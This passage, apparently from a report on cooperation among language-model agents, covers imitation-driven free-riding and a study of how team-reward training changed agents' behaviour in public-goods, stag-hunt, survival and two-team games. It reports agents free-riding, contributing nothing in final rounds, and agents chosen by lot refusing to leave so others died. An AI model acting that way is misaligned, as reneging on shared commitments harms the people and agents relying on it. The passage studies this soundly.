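Imitation may explain this. In five of the games, agents tended to copy the ones they could see, so once some started to free-ride, others followed. In a threshold game, imitation could also help a group work together towards the target, but in this experiment it did more harm than good. When Ilami and Heydari gave every group 40 links, groups did worst in the three games with conflicting interests when the links formed two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. Agents in a cluster saw mostly one another, which may have let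 bad habits take hold.

The kind of information the factories share may therefore matter. Information about stocks and backlogs can help an agent plan its orders. A record of who paid for fast parts can help it reciprocate, but also shows it that others are getting away with paying nothing.

The evidence is limited to one small model and 12 runs per condition. The comparison between the two types of game has a one-sided p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible when ranking three games against three, so stronger evidence on the general pattern would require more games.

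Language models have an advantage over reward learners because they can begin with a strong tendency to cooperate, which makes cooperation the best choice for the other agents too. The independent learners in the earlier stag hunt began by choosing almost at random. In one of Ilami and Heydari's games, a stag hunt that required all ten agents to cooperate, groups of language models succeeded almost regardless of how much the agents could see.

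### A model trained on a team reward

Further training can weaken that tendency, even when the reward is entirely collective. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in teams. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. The team works on a task such as building software, and training gives every member the same credit for the result, without measuring individual contributions. This kind of full team reward worked imperfectly in Clean Up, but it improved teamwork on the model's own tasks. Average scores on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent.

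Zarov and colleagues then tested versions saved during training in games that were not part of it. The following table shows how much agents contributed in a repeated public-goods game:

| Training step | Average share of endowment contributed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 200 | 51% |

Contributions rose sharply during training, then collapsed and partly recovered, so comparing only the first and last rows would hide the effect of training. Every version gave generously at the start of a game, but from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71 per cent of games, compared with 23 per cent at step 100.

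The decline was steadier in a stag hunt, where at least six of eight agents had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while choosing the hare guaranteed 4 tokens. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent during training. Groups played three rounds each, and their success rate fell from almost all rounds to about half. If agents had chosen independently at the lower rate, groups would have succeeded in only about a quarter of rounds, so some groups seem to have settled on the stag together and others on the hare.

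The agents' written reasoning suggests that this came more from fear than from greed. As training went on, they mentioned the safety of the guaranteed tokens more often, but not their self-interest. Their reasoning also grew from about 700 words to 1,100, and they coordinated less. This resembles Li and Shirado's finding, although here longer reasoning made agents doubt one another rather than plan to exploit one another.

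In another game, eight crew members had a limited supply of air, and two had to leave for the others to survive. As in the factories' two-day game, too many could volunteer as well as too few. Early in training, an average of 0.73 more members left per game than necessary. Later versions wasted fewer lives, and in all 270 games up to step 190, enough members left in time. At step 200, however, two of 30 groups ran out of air. They had drawn lots, but most of those chosen stayed, and nobody took their place.

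The agents managed a shared fishery without difficulty. Their requests stayed within 6 per cent of the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. But the game gave them the quota, whereas the reward learners in the orchard had to discover how much they could safely harvest. This is a practical strength of language models, because if someone can calculate the right share for each agent, the prompt can include it.

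A game with two teams offers the most direct evidence on whether a team reward makes agents help other groups. Agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, use them against the other team or put them into a pool that benefited all eight players. The share of tokens used against the other team fell from 56 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent by the end of training. Agents instead kept most of those tokens or gave them to their own team, and they never put more than 1 per cent into the common pool.

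The team reward therefore seems to have made agents less hostile to outsiders without making them generous. This makes sense, because in training the agents learned to work efficiently with partners who had the same reward, and never had to give up any reward of their own to help them. A company that trains its factories' agents on joint profit shouldn't expect them to bear costs for another firm's factories.

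Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model on individual rewards, so they can't tell whether the team reward caused the changes or other kinds of training would have had the same effect. They also report only one training run. Because cooperation swung between saved versions, a developer who tests a model once and then continues training may end up with a much less cooperative one.

Letting agents punish one another after each round made the public-goods results stable, and agents contributed between 94 and 97 per cent of their endowment at every stage of training. Other models may be less willing to punish. In Li and Shirado's tests, GPT-4o paid to punish a player who had taken points from someone else in 98 of 100 trials, but o1 did so in only 59. For factories run by language models, an automatic fine in a contract would avoid this problem because it wouldn't depend on any agent's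 willingness to impose it.
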